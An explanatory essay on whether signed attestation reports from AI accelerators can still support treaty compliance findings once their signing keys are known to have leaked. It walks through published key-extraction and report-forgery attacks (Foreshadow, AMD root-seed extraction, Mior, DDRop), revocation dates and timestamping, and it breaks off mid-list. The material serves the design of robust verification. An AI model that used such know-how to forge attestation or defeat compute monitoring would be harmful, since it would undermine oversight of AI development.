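# Can attestation evidence still be trusted if its signing key had already been compromised?

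## How signed chip reports become treaty evidence, and what a leaked key changes

Remote attestation lets a computer chip give a remote party evidence of what it is and what it is running. The chip takes a fingerprint of its firmware and software, puts it in a short report, and signs the report with a private key stored inside the chip. Engineers call the signed report attestation evidence and the private key an attestation key. Companies already use attestation to check that a cloud provider has not swapped the software on a server they rent. NVIDIA, which designs AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models), offers attestation for anything from one chip to a worldwide fleet.

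States could use the same reports to check on each other. Suppose a treaty allows large AI data centres to run only approved software. Every accelerator signs a report each day, a treaty body collects the reports, and at the end of the year it declares the state compliant or not. This declaration is a compliance finding, a formal conclusion about a state's conduct over a stated period. The state being checked is the host, and the party checking it is the monitor. Similar proposals exist, but much of the technology does not yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features inside AI chips as one of six possible layers of verification.

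All of this depends on the private key staying private. Anyone who copies the key out of the chip can sign whatever they like with it, and no test of the signature will distinguish the result from a genuine report. The leak may also be discovered years later, after the treaty body has filed the reports and closed its findings. The body would then have to decide how much the reports and findings are still worth. No AI treaty of this kind is in force, so nobody has had to decide this in a real case. The arguments come from people who have faced similar problems elsewhere: the writers of standards for digital certificates, software companies that sign their code, arms controllers and international lawyers.

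### From the chip to the finding

*RFC 9334*, a reference document from the internet standards body IETF, divides attestation among three roles. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it against a policy, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Under a treaty, the attester would be the host's chip, the verifier a checking service run by the monitor, and the relying party the treaty body.

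To request a report, the monitor sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip has to include the nonce in its report, so the host cannot submit an old report instead.

The chip then measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can in practice build a second file that matches the first. What goes into the hash varies between systems. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run a program inside an enclave, a region of memory closed to everything else on the machine. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that an enclave's measurement covers the parts of the program's starting code and data that its developer chose to include. A measurement therefore identifies what the chip loaded,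 but doesn't show whether that software is any good or what it did afterwards.

Next, the chip signs the measurement together with the nonce and sends the report. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the checks that follow for the company's accelerators. The checker fetches the chip's certificate and confirms that it is valid, uses it to verify the report's signature, and compares the measurements of the firmware and the driver (the software through which the computer operates the accelerator) with reference values. This is a customer's understanding and not NVIDIA's own account, but it follows the general scheme.

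If every check passes, the monitor knows only that a chip with a particular key reported particular software when it was queried. A compliance finding covers a whole state for a whole year, so the treaty body also has to combine reports from thousands of chips over that year, establish that there are no chips it doesn't know about, and judge that approved software means compliant conduct. Each of those steps can fail without any key leaking. A leaked key is a worse failure because the treaty body can no longer rely on the individual reports, on which all the other steps depend.

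### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses two keys that belong together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*),

and anyone can then test the result by computing

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which gives pass or fail.

If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the private key can produce a signature *s* that passes verification, and an *s* made for one message fails for any other.

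The signature test uses only the public key, the message and the signature. A pass shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but not who signed it or when. To conclude that "State A's chip signed this on 3 March", one must also assume that only the chip had the key and that the date is true. The date in the report can't prove when it was signed, because the signer chooses the whole message, including the date. A thief who gets the key today can sign a report dated two years ago, and it will pass.

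The monitor also needs some reason to think that a given public key belongs to a real chip and not to some other computer. A certificate provides one. It is a signed statement from an issuer, here the chip's manufacturer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The manufacturer's signing key may have its own certificate from a more senior key, and so on up to a root key that verifiers accept without further proof. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the chain for AMD's server processors. Each chip's signing key has a certificate in a chain that ends at the AMD Root Key, and customers fetch the certificates from a server that AMD runs.

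When a manufacturer learns that a chip's key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that the certificate should no longer be trusted, but it cannot get the key back or undo signatures. Verifiers learn of the revocation from a list or by asking the issuer directly. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service they can query for the current status of the certificates that identify NVIDIA devices. According to the company's *GPU Claims*, its verification results show a certificate as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and can include a reason for a revocation.

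A live status check shows whether a key can be trusted now, but a treaty body reviewing old reports needs to know whether the key could be trusted when each report was signed. It therefore has to distinguish the revocation date, when the issuer recorded the certificate as revoked, from the invalidity date, when the key is known or suspected to have been compromised. The invalidity date can be much earlier, yet some software treats signatures as bad only from the revocation date.

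### Five dates and one invented case

Suppose State A's accelerators begin signing daily reports on 1 January of Year 1. The treaty body finds State A compliant on 31 December of both Year 1 and Year 2. On 1 September of Year 3, researchers publish a flaw that lets someone extract the attestation keys, and the manufacturer revokes the keys the same day. The flaw has been in the chips from the start. The earliest trace of misuse that investigators find dates from 1 July of Year 2.

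Five events then need dates.

| Event | Date for State A's chips | What the treaty body has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Key first extractable | 1 January, Year 1 | The flaw was there from the start |
| Key first extracted | Unknown, but no later than 1 July, Year 2 | The earliest trace of misuse |
| Report signed | A different day for each report | The date in the report, plus any record the body kept of receiving it |
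| Compromise discovered | 1 September, Year 3 | The researchers' publication |
| Key revoked | 1 September, Year 3 | The manufacturer's notice |

A report's value as evidence depends on whether the chip signed it before or after someone first extracted the key. The compromise window runs from that extraction, when someone else could first sign with the key, until the key's revocation. Here it lasted at least 14 months, counting from the trace, and at most 32, counting from the first day. The treaty body cannot determine the true length from the reports, so somebody has to choose an invalidity date, and there are three obvious candidates.

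One possible date for the theft is 1 January of Year 1, which assumes that the thief took the key at the first opportunity. On that assumption, every report the chips ever signed is suspect, and both findings lose their support.

Another possibility is that the key leaked on 1 July of Year 2. All of the reports behind the Year 1 finding would then still be usable. For Year 2, only the reports from the first 181 days would be, and losing the other 184 days leaves too little evidence for a conclusion about the whole year. Even the Year 1 finding holds only if the treaty body can show that it received the reports in its files during Year 1, because a thief could use the key to sign backdated replacements.

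The last candidate date is 1 September of Year 3, when the key was revoked. With this date, both findings stand, and so do the reports from the first eight months of Year 3. The choice is hard to defend because there is a trace of misuse from 14 months earlier. But a treaty body will end up using this date if it lets its software treat revocation as the start of the compromise.

So the same flaw and the same reports can cast doubt on two findings, one or none, depending on a single date that someone enters in a record.

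### Foreshadow

Intel supplies an enclave, called the Quoting Enclave, that holds an SGX machine's attestation key and signs its reports. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted that key in *Foreshadow*. They used it to sign counterfeit reports that convinced a remote party a genuine enclave was running, when the code was running outside SGX under their full control. They reported that the extracted keys affected millions of devices.

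Two teams found the flaw independently. A group at KU Leuven in Belgium told Intel on 3 January 2018, and a group from Israel, the United States and Australia did so on 23 January. The flaw became public on 14 August, when Intel published its advisory, *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018). The advisory lists affected chips including sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors and two families of Xeon server chips.

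Some of the five dates are known for Foreshadow. The keys had been extractable for as long as the affected chips had been in use. There are two dates of discovery, because Intel and the researchers knew about the flaw more than seven months before the people relying on SGX reports did. It is unknown whether anyone extracted a key with bad intent, or when. Two teams reported the flaw within three weeks of each other, so a third could plausibly have found it and told nobody, though this is speculation. Van Bulck and colleagues thought a victim would be unlikely to detect the attack afterwards, because it leaves no traces in typical logs.

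Intel responded by releasing new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, some of it before the August announcement. It also used a process it calls TCB recovery, which involves patching a broken part of the trusted computing base (TCB) and issuing new attestation credentials. The TCB is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. A patched machine got a higher security version number and new attestation keys. Its reports also began to show whether hyperthreading, a feature that lets two tasks share a processor core, was on, because some risk remained when it was. Intel let whoever checked the report decide whether to accept that risk.

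CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates warnings about software flaws, went a little further. It advised users to consider replacing the keys of their SGX systems and applications, in case an attacker had already taken the old ones. This was sound advice, but like TCB recovery, a new key makes only later reports trustworthy, not those the machine has already signed. Patches were also often slow to arrive, and a machine whose owner never installs the patch keeps signing with the old key. Intel's checking service marks such machines as out of date, but the relying party decides how to respond. Van Schaik and colleagues found that PowerDVD, a film player that used SGX to protect the decryption keys of its discs, accepted out-of-date machines because rejecting them would have shut out paying customers.

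SGX's signature scheme also made the damage spread. With ordinary signatures, each chip has its own public key, so a valid signature points to one chip. SGX used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), in which each chip has its own private key but one public key verifies signatures from the whole group. In EPID's unlinkable mode, an observer, even Intel, can confirm that some member of the group signed a report but cannot tell which chip it was or whether two reports came from the same chip. The aim was privacy, which is a reasonable goal for a home computer.

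Suppose a group has 10,000 chips and a thief extracts the key of one. With ordinary signatures, only that chip's reports are in doubt, provided that someone can work out which chip it was. With unlinkable group signatures, any report from the group might come from the thief, as long as he keeps the stolen key to himself. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in the whole SGX ecosystem. A treaty body would want every report to identify its chip, which is possible with AMD's server processors because their signing keys are unique to each machine. But identifying the chip helps only if the thief took a few keys, and in State A's case the flaw is in every chip.

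### When new keys do not help

TCB recovery assumes that the thief cannot get the new key as well. AMD built its signing keys with this in mind. In simplified form, each chip contains a secret root seed, and firmware versions have numbers from 0 to 255. The seed for the highest version is the root seed itself, and each lower one is the hash of the one above:

*K*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *K*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*K*ᵢ).

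A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so whoever holds the seed for version 7 can compute the seeds for version 6 and below but not the one for version 8. A thief who breaks old firmware therefore gets nothing that works for a machine running newer firmware, and the customer can insist on reports from the newer version.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed itself on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips to use this design. With it, they could compute the key for any firmware version, past or future, and forge a valid report for any firmware. Updating the firmware therefore doesn't make such a chip's reports trustworthy again.

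AMD replied in April 2026 that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That may be a fair way to rank repairs, but it is not reassuring for anyone holding old reports from these chips. AMD had briefly acknowledged the underlying flaw in 2021, and Shen and Qin published a working software attack in 2026. The keys therefore became extractable at least about five years before outsiders learned that software alone could extract them.

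### False reports from a genuine key

A report can also be false even if the key never leaked, because an attacker can get the chip to sign a false report with its own key. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this on AMD's server processors with an attack called Mior, which makes the processor produce a validly signed report describing software other than what is running (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

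A leaked key and a tricked chip require different repairs. Someone with a leaked key can sign any number of forged reports on any computer, with any date, even after the host has scrapped the chip. The manufacturer's remedy is to revoke the key. Someone who tricks a genuine chip needs that chip for each false report, and revoking its key would not fix the flaw because the key has not leaked. The manufacturer has to fix the firmware, and verifiers have to refuse reports from the unfixed version.

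The difference is smaller for old evidence, because in both cases the treaty body has reports that pass every test but may be false from some unknown date onwards. The five dates still apply, except that "chip first made to sign falsely" replaces "key first extracted".

### A robbed owner and a cheating one

In ordinary key theft, the key's owner is the victim. A software company whose signing key leaks will lose customers if criminals sign malware in its name, so it has a strong incentive to search its logs, report the loss and ask for revocation from the earliest date that fits the facts. Revocation works tolerably well when the owner has this incentive.

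The manufacturer hides a chip's attestation key from the chip's owner so that the owner cannot forge reports. But the owner has physical possession of the chip. If the owner is a state, it also has plenty of time and money to extract the key, and it has a motive if a treaty limits something it wants to do. A state that extracts keys from its own chips will not report a theft, because it has lost nothing.

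Chip makers have mostly not promised to withstand physical attacks. The usual security model for confidential computing, which includes SGX and AMD's equivalent, treats the host's software as hostile but leaves out attackers who can physically work on the machine. When researchers reported a way for such an attacker to compromise AMD's protected virtual machines, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no fix because the attack fell outside its published threat model. That limit is understandable, since AMD's customers mostly worry about a cloud provider's software and few expect the provider to take a server apart. But a treaty body's main concern is an attacker with physical access.

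The problem is also practical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that someone with physical access can forge attestation reports on TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. The Hacker News describes another physical attack that extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had "trusted" status. A host could therefore install every patch and still forge reports.

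Which reports a treaty body should suspect depends on who took the key. If a foreign intelligence service has State A's keys and State A does not, the reports State A delivered each morning through the agreed channel are still true, and the suspect ones are those that arrive from somewhere else. If State A is the forger, the false reports are the ones that arrived on time through the agreed channel. Good delivery records therefore help identify forgeries after a theft, but are worth very little when the state itself is cheating. The same is true of State A's own logs, which a robbed state would want to open and a cheating one could have edited. There are also cases in between, such as a data-centre company that forges reports without telling its government. All of these cases can look alike from outside.

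### Four views

There are broadly four views on what the treaty body should do with State A's reports and its own two findings. The first is that it should discard everything, because if somebody could have had the key, no signature made with it proves anything, whatever its date. The second is that it should keep only the reports that someone can prove are older than the compromise. The third is that an old signature is now weaker evidence, which the treaty body should weigh with inspections, intelligence and other evidence. The fourth, held by lawyers, is that a finding the body properly closed should stand until a new and decisive fact appears, and the news that a key could have leaked may not be such a fact.

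People who hold these views disagree mostly about whether anyone can establish when the key was first compromised, and about who gains when old evidence falls into doubt. A rule that throws out State A's reports, for example, may benefit State A.

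## The view that everything the key signed must be discarded

The case for throwing out all of State A's reports starts with what cryptographers mean by a secure signature. The standard definition comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. It takes the form of a contest between an attacker and an honest signer:

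1. The signer generates a private key and a public key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker hands over any messages he likes and the signer signs them. He may study each signature before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker produces a message *m*′ and a signature *s*′. He wins if Verify(public key, *m*′, *s*′) passes and the signer never signed *m*′.

A signature scheme is secure if an attacker who can get signatures on any messages he chooses, and has a realistic amount of computing time, has no more than a negligible chance of forging a signature on any other message. Cryptographers call this demanding standard existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. A single forgery is enough to break the scheme, even if the forged message is nonsense. The *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, from the US standards agency NIST, aims for a stricter version,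 in which a new signature on a message the signer has already signed also counts as a forgery.

But the attacker in this contest never gets the private key. Anyone who has it can skip the second step, pick a message the signer never signed, compute *s*′ = Sign(private key, *m*′) and win every time. Goldwasser and colleagues ranked four ways of breaking a signature scheme by severity and put learning the private key at the top, as a "total break". Any proof that State A's signature scheme is secure remains correct after 1 September of Year 3, but it no longer applies to State A's chips, because somebody else may have the key that the proof assumes is secret.

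A better test would not help either. The chip and the thief run the same algorithm with the same key, so for any given report their signatures are either identical or, in schemes that add randomness, drawn from the same distribution. The treaty body could not tell a genuine signature from a forged one even with unlimited computing power, whereas most cryptography relies on attackers not having enough computing power. A careless thief might leave some quirk in the report itself, but the treaty body can't rely on that.

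Itkis and Reyzin write in *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying* that if an ordinary signer's key leaks, all the signer's signatures become "worthless", including past ones. They point out that an honest signer could re-issue the old signatures with a new key. This works for a contract, which the signer can reread and sign again, but even an honest State A could not do the same for its attestations, because a chip cannot go back and measure what it was running on 3 March of Year 1.

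### The shell model and the chain model

Software that checks signatures has to turn this into a pass or a fail by checking every certificate between the manufacturer's root key and the chip. Rules differ on when those certificates must be valid, and *How to avoid the Breakdown of Public Key Infrastructures* (Braun, Hülsing and colleagues, 2013) formally defines the main ones. In the definitions, the certificates run from 1 (the root) to *N* (the chip), *T*ₛ is the time of signing, and *T*ᵥ is the time of checking.

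- **Shell model:** every certificate from 1 to *N* is within its dates and unrevoked at *T*ᵥ.
- **Chain model:** certificate *N* was within its dates and unrevoked at *T*ₛ, and each certificate above it was within its dates and unrevoked when its holder issued the next one down.

Suppose the treaty body rechecks a report dated 3 March of Year 1 on 2 September of Year 3. Under the shell model, the report fails regardless of when it was signed, because the manufacturer revoked the chip's certificate the day before the recheck. Under the chain model, it passes if the body accepts the report's date and treats the key as sound until its revocation.

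The date on a report is hard to trust because someone who stole the key can backdate it. The chain model also requires somebody to know when the compromise happened. Braun and colleagues therefore say that the shell model "must be used" if nobody can distinguish legitimate signatures from malicious ones after a key compromise. This concession is more persuasive because their paper aims to move away from the shell model, under which a leak at one certificate issuer invalidates every certificate and signature that depends on that issuer, including those made before the leak.

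A treaty body would not want the whole shell model, however. An expired certificate fails the test as a revoked one does, so every compliance finding would lose its support once its certificate expired, even if no key ever leaked. The model suits a web browser, which checks a signature moments after the server makes it, much better than an archive. HARICA's *Enum Class ValidationModel*, a page of documentation for European signature-checking software, lists both models as options. Somebody who wants to discard State A's reports needs only the shell model's rule on revocation.

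In State A's case, this view means that every report from Year 1 and Year 2 must be discarded, so neither compliance finding has signed evidence to support it.

### Malware that outlived its certificate

*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) describes a risk of a more forgiving rule. (PUP stands for "potentially unwanted programs", such as adware.) The paper examines Authenticode, Microsoft's system for signing Windows software. Publishers could have a third party timestamp a signed program so that its signature stayed valid after the certificate expired. In the researchers' tests, Windows still accepted a program after the issuer revoked its certificate, even if the program was malware, as long as the timestamp was older than the revocation date. Of the 142,513 signed programs in their collection, nearly all of them unwanted or malicious, 42% had a timestamp.

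Windows was in effect treating every publisher with a revoked certificate as the victim of a theft. If a thief took the key, programs timestamped before the theft are fine and users should be able to keep them. If the publisher was a criminal all along, the timestamps prove only that he signed some programs early, and those are as bad as his later ones.

For criminal publishers, Kotzias and colleagues proposed hard revocation, in which the issuer sets the revocation date to the day it issued the certificate, so that no timestamp is early enough to keep a signature valid. They called the existing practice soft revocation. Their proposal needed no change to the way issuers publish revocations, but the researchers acknowledged some drawbacks. The issuer must decide whether the key's owner is a victim or a culprit. The backdated entry hides when the issuer learned of the problem. A criminal could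 also report his own key stolen to try to get a soft revocation, which would leave his older programs valid.

### When the owner is the suspect

If State A extracted the keys from its own chips, it is in the position of the criminal publisher. A timestamp on each false report would confirm only that State A delivered it on time. The monitor's nonce does not help either, because State A received every random number on time and could put it in a false report as easily as in a true one. The nonce may stop an outsider from forging a report for 3 March of Year 1, because he would have to know which number the monitor sent that day.

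The flaw was in State A's chips from the first day, so there is no date before which the key was certainly safe. In this case, people who would keep only evidence that provably predates the compromise ought to reach the same answer as people who would discard everything.

Even if a flaw is harmless until somebody finds it, the treaty body would have to guess when State A found this one, because governments keep secret what their engineers know. State A may have known nothing until Year 2, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges existing chips "likely insecure" against the most capable states. Less capable attackers may succeed too, since Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets got around the hardware security of leading companies. They also note that flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot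 be fixed after manufacture. By their rough estimate, replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators would cost $120 billion, and that would not make the old reports any more trustworthy.

Even with State A under suspicion, the rule would be too broad if extracting a key always left marks on the chip. Inspectors could look for the marks, and there would be much less reason to discard the reports of an unmarked chip. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips used for treaty verification need not be impossible to tamper with, so long as tampering leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material. Chips whose keys can be extracted without leaving marks fail Ansari's standard, and the argument for discarding their reports is unaffected.

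### Honest reports and unproved compliance

The comparison with malware is imperfect. Revoking a criminal publisher's certificate from its first day loses nothing of value if he signed only malware, but State A's chips may have signed true reports for most of their lives. Suppose State A forged every report from 1 July of Year 2 onward. By 1 September of Year 3, the body has 973 days of reports, and it discards them all, including 546 days of true reports along with 427 days of false ones. If State A's key was stolen and State A never cheated, the body discards even more true reports.

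The treaty body also knows less than the issuer in the malware case. Kotzias and colleagues wanted hard revocation for owners the issuer believed were malicious. The treaty body knows that the keys were extractable and has a trace of misuse, but it does not know who was responsible. Hard revocation would treat State A as the culprit before anyone had shown that it was.

The argument from the definition also covers only the signature, and something else might still separate true reports from forged ones. Braun and colleagues' "must" likewise applies only if nothing else can. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) calls data signed with a leaked key "suspect", but says the signature may keep "some value" if other mechanisms have protected the data since before the compromise.

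If the body does discard everything, it will no longer have enough evidence to conclude that State A either complied with the treaty or violated it. To find a violation, it would need evidence of one, such as an unapproved model or a witness who saw one running. The trace from 1 July of Year 2 shows only that somebody used a key. If investigators could tie the forgery to State A, it would be fair to ask why a compliant state would forge anything, but they would have to make that connection first.

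A state should not be held in violation just because its signatures can no longer be trusted. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate with verification could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural breach in its own right. But a state chooses to refuse an inspection, whereas State A may only have bought flawed chips. If untrustworthy signatures counted as a violation, any rival who leaked State A's keys could put it in breach.

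### What the treaty body would have left

Besides the chips' own security features, Baker and colleagues list five layers of verification: taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Taps and meters help with Years 1 and 2 only if somebody had installed them by then and kept the readings. Even then, they are poor evidence of which software was running. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives an error rate for detecting training this way. Rerunning a sample of the old work on a trusted computer would be more informative, but it requires the original data, and one option Baker and colleagues give for protecting confidentiality is to store such data only briefly, perhaps for days.

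People who helped forge reports may still remember it after other evidence is gone. Forging reports from thousands of chips would probably take specialists, and there are few of them. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, and another thought Europe had at least 200. Inspectors would therefore have a fairly short list of people to interview, although a government that forges reports has presumably considered who might talk. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews and whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal or practised at lying they are.

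The old reports would also still have some use. State A delivered them, so they are still its own account of what it ran. If a witness or power meter readings contradict them, the treaty body can hold State A to what it declared.

People who would discard the signatures can accept all of this and still argue that a gap in the record is better than false assurance, because everyone can see a gap. The treaty body can respond to a gap with the steps that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. A false finding of compliance gives nobody a reason to investigate, and the other parties keep limiting their own AI programmes while State A does not.

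Discarding everything the key signed seems right after a single serious compromise. But states accept limits largely because they are assured that others are doing the same, and some might leave a treaty if its last two years became unverified. Such compromises may also not be rare. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. Many of these presumably exposed no attestation keys, but a treaty body that discarded its evidence whenever a key was exposed could have trouble keeping a few consecutive years on record.

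## The view that evidence older than the compromise stands: invalidity dates and timestamps

Some of what a compromised key signed can still be trusted, because nobody can use a key before getting hold of it. If the treaty body can prove that a signed report existed before anyone extracted the key, the chip must have signed it, and the later leak doesn't affect that signature. The treaty body should therefore accept an old signature if a trusted proof shows that it existed before the invalidity date.

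Four times are involved. *T*ₛ is the time of signing. *P* is the earliest time at which a trusted proof shows that the signature existed. *C* is the invalidity date somebody has recorded for the key, and *X* is the moment when someone other than the chip could first sign with it. The argument works if they fall in this order:

*T*ₛ ≤ *P* < *C* ≤ *X*

The signing time can't be later than the proof, because nobody can prove that a signature exists before the chip has made it. The treaty body can compare two dates to check that *P* comes before *C*, but it can't check that *C* is no later than *X*, because *X* is usually unknown.

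If *C* is too late, the body may accept forgeries. Suppose somebody extracted State A's keys on 1 January of Year 1, but the manufacturer recorded an invalidity date of 1 July of Year 2. Any forgeries from the 546 days in between would count as good evidence. If *C* is much too early, the body rejects true reports. A report that fails the test may still be genuine but lack old enough proof that it existed.

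### Two dates in a revocation list

Issuers commonly announce revoked certificates in a certificate revocation list, a signed and dated list that they reissue at intervals. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), known to engineers as RFC 5280, defines the format used on the internet. Each entry gives a certificate's serial number and revocation date, and the issuer can add an invalidity date. An entry for one of State A's chips might have a revocation date of 1 September of Year 3 and an invalidity date of 1 July of Year 2.

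The invalidity date is an optional, non-critical field. Software that finds a critical field it can't process must not use the revocation list to judge the status of any certificate, but it may skip a non-critical field it doesn't recognise. This is a reasonable choice for the internet, since making the invalidity date critical would leave older software with no revocation information. However, two programs can process the same entry and reach different results about an old signature. Cooper and colleagues strongly encourage issuers to publish the invalidity date when they know it, but don't require issuers or software to support the field.

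Cooper and colleagues advise issuers not to get around the problem by putting the earlier date in the revocation field, which all software reads. When an issuer first lists a certificate as revoked, the revocation date should not be earlier than the lists it has already published. The likely reason is that the lists would contradict each other. Suppose the manufacturer published a list on 1 August of Year 3 that did not include State A's chips, and a month later published another that gave their revocation date as 1 July of Year 2. The first signed list would imply that the certificates were in force in August, and the second that they had lapsed thirteen months earlier. An invalidity date of 1 July of Year 2 would not conflict with the August list, because it is a statement about the key, and the manufacturer may not have known in August that the key had leaked.

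A treaty body that expects to reopen findings years later should save every certificate revocation list as it appears. RFC 5280 does not require a complete list to include expired certificates, so the entry for a revoked chip, including its revocation and invalidity dates, can disappear once the chip's certificate expires.

### Backdating for software that reads one date

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules for website certificates, makes an exception to this advice. Under its rules, an issuer that finds a key was compromised before the published revocation date should move that date back. The rule exists because some of the software that secures web connections treats the revocation date as the first day of the compromise. The Forum also recommends leaving most other fields out of an entry, and the invalidity date would be among them.

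Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has the same exception in its own policy. An issuer may backdate only when the reason for revocation is a compromised key. It may later move the date further back, but should never move it forward.

For State A's chips, backdating the revocation date would stop a good deal of bad evidence from being accepted. Software that reads only a revocation date of 1 September of Year 3 would accept timestamped reports from the 14 months after the first trace of misuse. If the manufacturer moved the date to 1 July of Year 2, the same software would reject those reports without needing an update.

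The drawback is that the entry no longer shows when the manufacturer revoked the certificate, a problem Kotzias and colleagues also saw in hard revocation. Although this matters little for browsers, it could matter a lot in a treaty dispute, where the parties may want to know whether the manufacturer, or the government that regulates it, held back news of the compromise. Saved copies of earlier lists would mostly solve this, because the first list to include a certificate shows roughly when the manufacturer revoked it.

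Mistakes under Mozilla's one-way rule would also be harder to fix under a treaty. If a browser wrongly rejects an old website certificate, the site gets a new one. But suppose investigators report a trace of misuse from February of Year 1, the manufacturer moves the invalidity date back to February, and the trace turns out to be a clerical error. Under a rule like Mozilla's, the date could not be corrected, and the Year 1 finding would remain unsupported. Chip manufacturers are not bound by rules for websites, so a treaty could allow corrections in both directions. It would then need to specify who may make them, because a state with influence over a manufacturer could benefit from a later date.

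### How a timestamp works

The treaty body also needs *P*, the proof that a report existed at a certain time. The date in the report won't do because the signer writes it. A trusted timestamp is a statement about time signed by a third party, called a timestamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard way to get one, known as RFC 3161. For State A's report of 10 March of Year 1, it would go like this:

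1. The monitor receives the report and computes a hash of its signature.
2. The monitor sends the authority a request containing the hash, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a fresh random number. The request does not identify the sender.
3. The authority builds a token from the hash, the current time, a serial number that it never reuses, an identifier for the policy it follows and the monitor's random number. It signs the token with a key that it keeps for timestamps alone and sends it back.
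4. The monitor checks the authority's signature, confirms that the hash in the token is the one it sent, and uses the random number to make sure that the answer is fresh. It should also check that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate. It then files the token with the report.

The timestamping authority never sees the report, because Adams and colleagues require it to timestamp only a hash and forbid it to examine the hash beyond checking its length. A government that doesn't want outsiders to learn what its data centres run can therefore let a foreign authority timestamp its reports.

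A token can state how accurate its time is, say to within one second, which is much more precise than a treaty body needs for daily reports. Delay is a bigger concern. A token proves only that the signature existed by the time the authority received its hash, so if a report is timestamped three months after it was signed, its *P* is also three months after the signing. Adams and colleagues suggest getting the token within minutes or hours of signing.

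They also describe how to use the token years later. The verifier checks that the token is genuine and belongs to this signature, that its time falls within the validity period of the signer's certificate, and that any revocation date for that certificate is later than the token's time. If so, the signature is valid. The procedure does not use the invalidity date. A verifier who followed it exactly would accept a timestamped report of 10 October of Year 2 from State A, even if the manufacturer's entry gave an invalidity date three months earlier.

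Adams and colleagues do allow for a compromise being discovered late. The policy that governs a signature can set a fixed period for the signer to report a compromised key, and nobody should treat the signature as final until that period ends. This suits a business that would notice a theft within weeks. In State A's case, 32 months passed between the first report and the publication of the flaw, so a period long enough to help would have kept both findings provisional for years. The method also relies on the signer to report the compromise, which a state that extracted its own keys won't do.

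### How the European standard validates an old signature

A draft of EN 319 102-1, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, gives the rule in more detail for electronic signatures on documents (ETSI, 2021). The 2024 edition, *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (ETSI, 2024), has the same sequence of validation steps. An EU regulation (EUR-Lex) lists that edition among the standards for services that validate qualified electronic signatures, the kind with the strongest standing in EU law.

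The procedure can end in a pass, a failure or "indeterminate". Suppose the treaty body uses it on 2 September of Year 3 to check the report of 10 March of Year 1. The basic check finds that the chip's certificate was revoked on 1 September of Year 3 and returns "indeterminate", because it has no evidence of when the chip signed. The software then looks for a proof of existence, ETSI's term for evidence that an object existed at a certain time. At first, the earliest proven time for the signature is the time of the check, but each valid timestamp can move it back. The timestamp token moves it to 10 March of Year 1, before the revocation, so the report passes.

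A timestamp token from after the revocation would have left the result at "indeterminate", which is correct because an old signature can be timestamped late. To fail a report as too late, the verifier needs evidence that it was signed after the revocation. ETSI recognises one kind of such evidence, a timestamp that the signer includes in the data before signing. Since the signed data already contains the timestamp, the signature must be newer.

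The monitor's nonce also gives the earliest possible signing time. If the monitor first sent a certain random number on 10 October of Year 2, no report containing it can be older. Combined with the timestamp, which gives the latest possible time, the nonce can narrow the signing time to a few minutes. The monitor has to be able to prove when it sent each number, so it should get its list of nonces timestamped too.

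The check becomes harder if a key higher up the certificate chain is compromised. Someone with the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could certify a nonexistent chip and issue a backdated revocation list that shows the certificate in good standing. A timestamp on the report's signature would not settle whether the certificate is genuine. ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319102 1v0120* (2015) states, in reply to a reviewer, that such a timestamp covers only the signature value and is no proof for the certificate or its revocation status. The treaty body would also have to timestamp the certificates and revocation lists before the manufacturer's key is compromised.

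ETSI's procedure for these cases works down the chain from the root and calculates a cut-off time:

1. Set the cut-off to the present.
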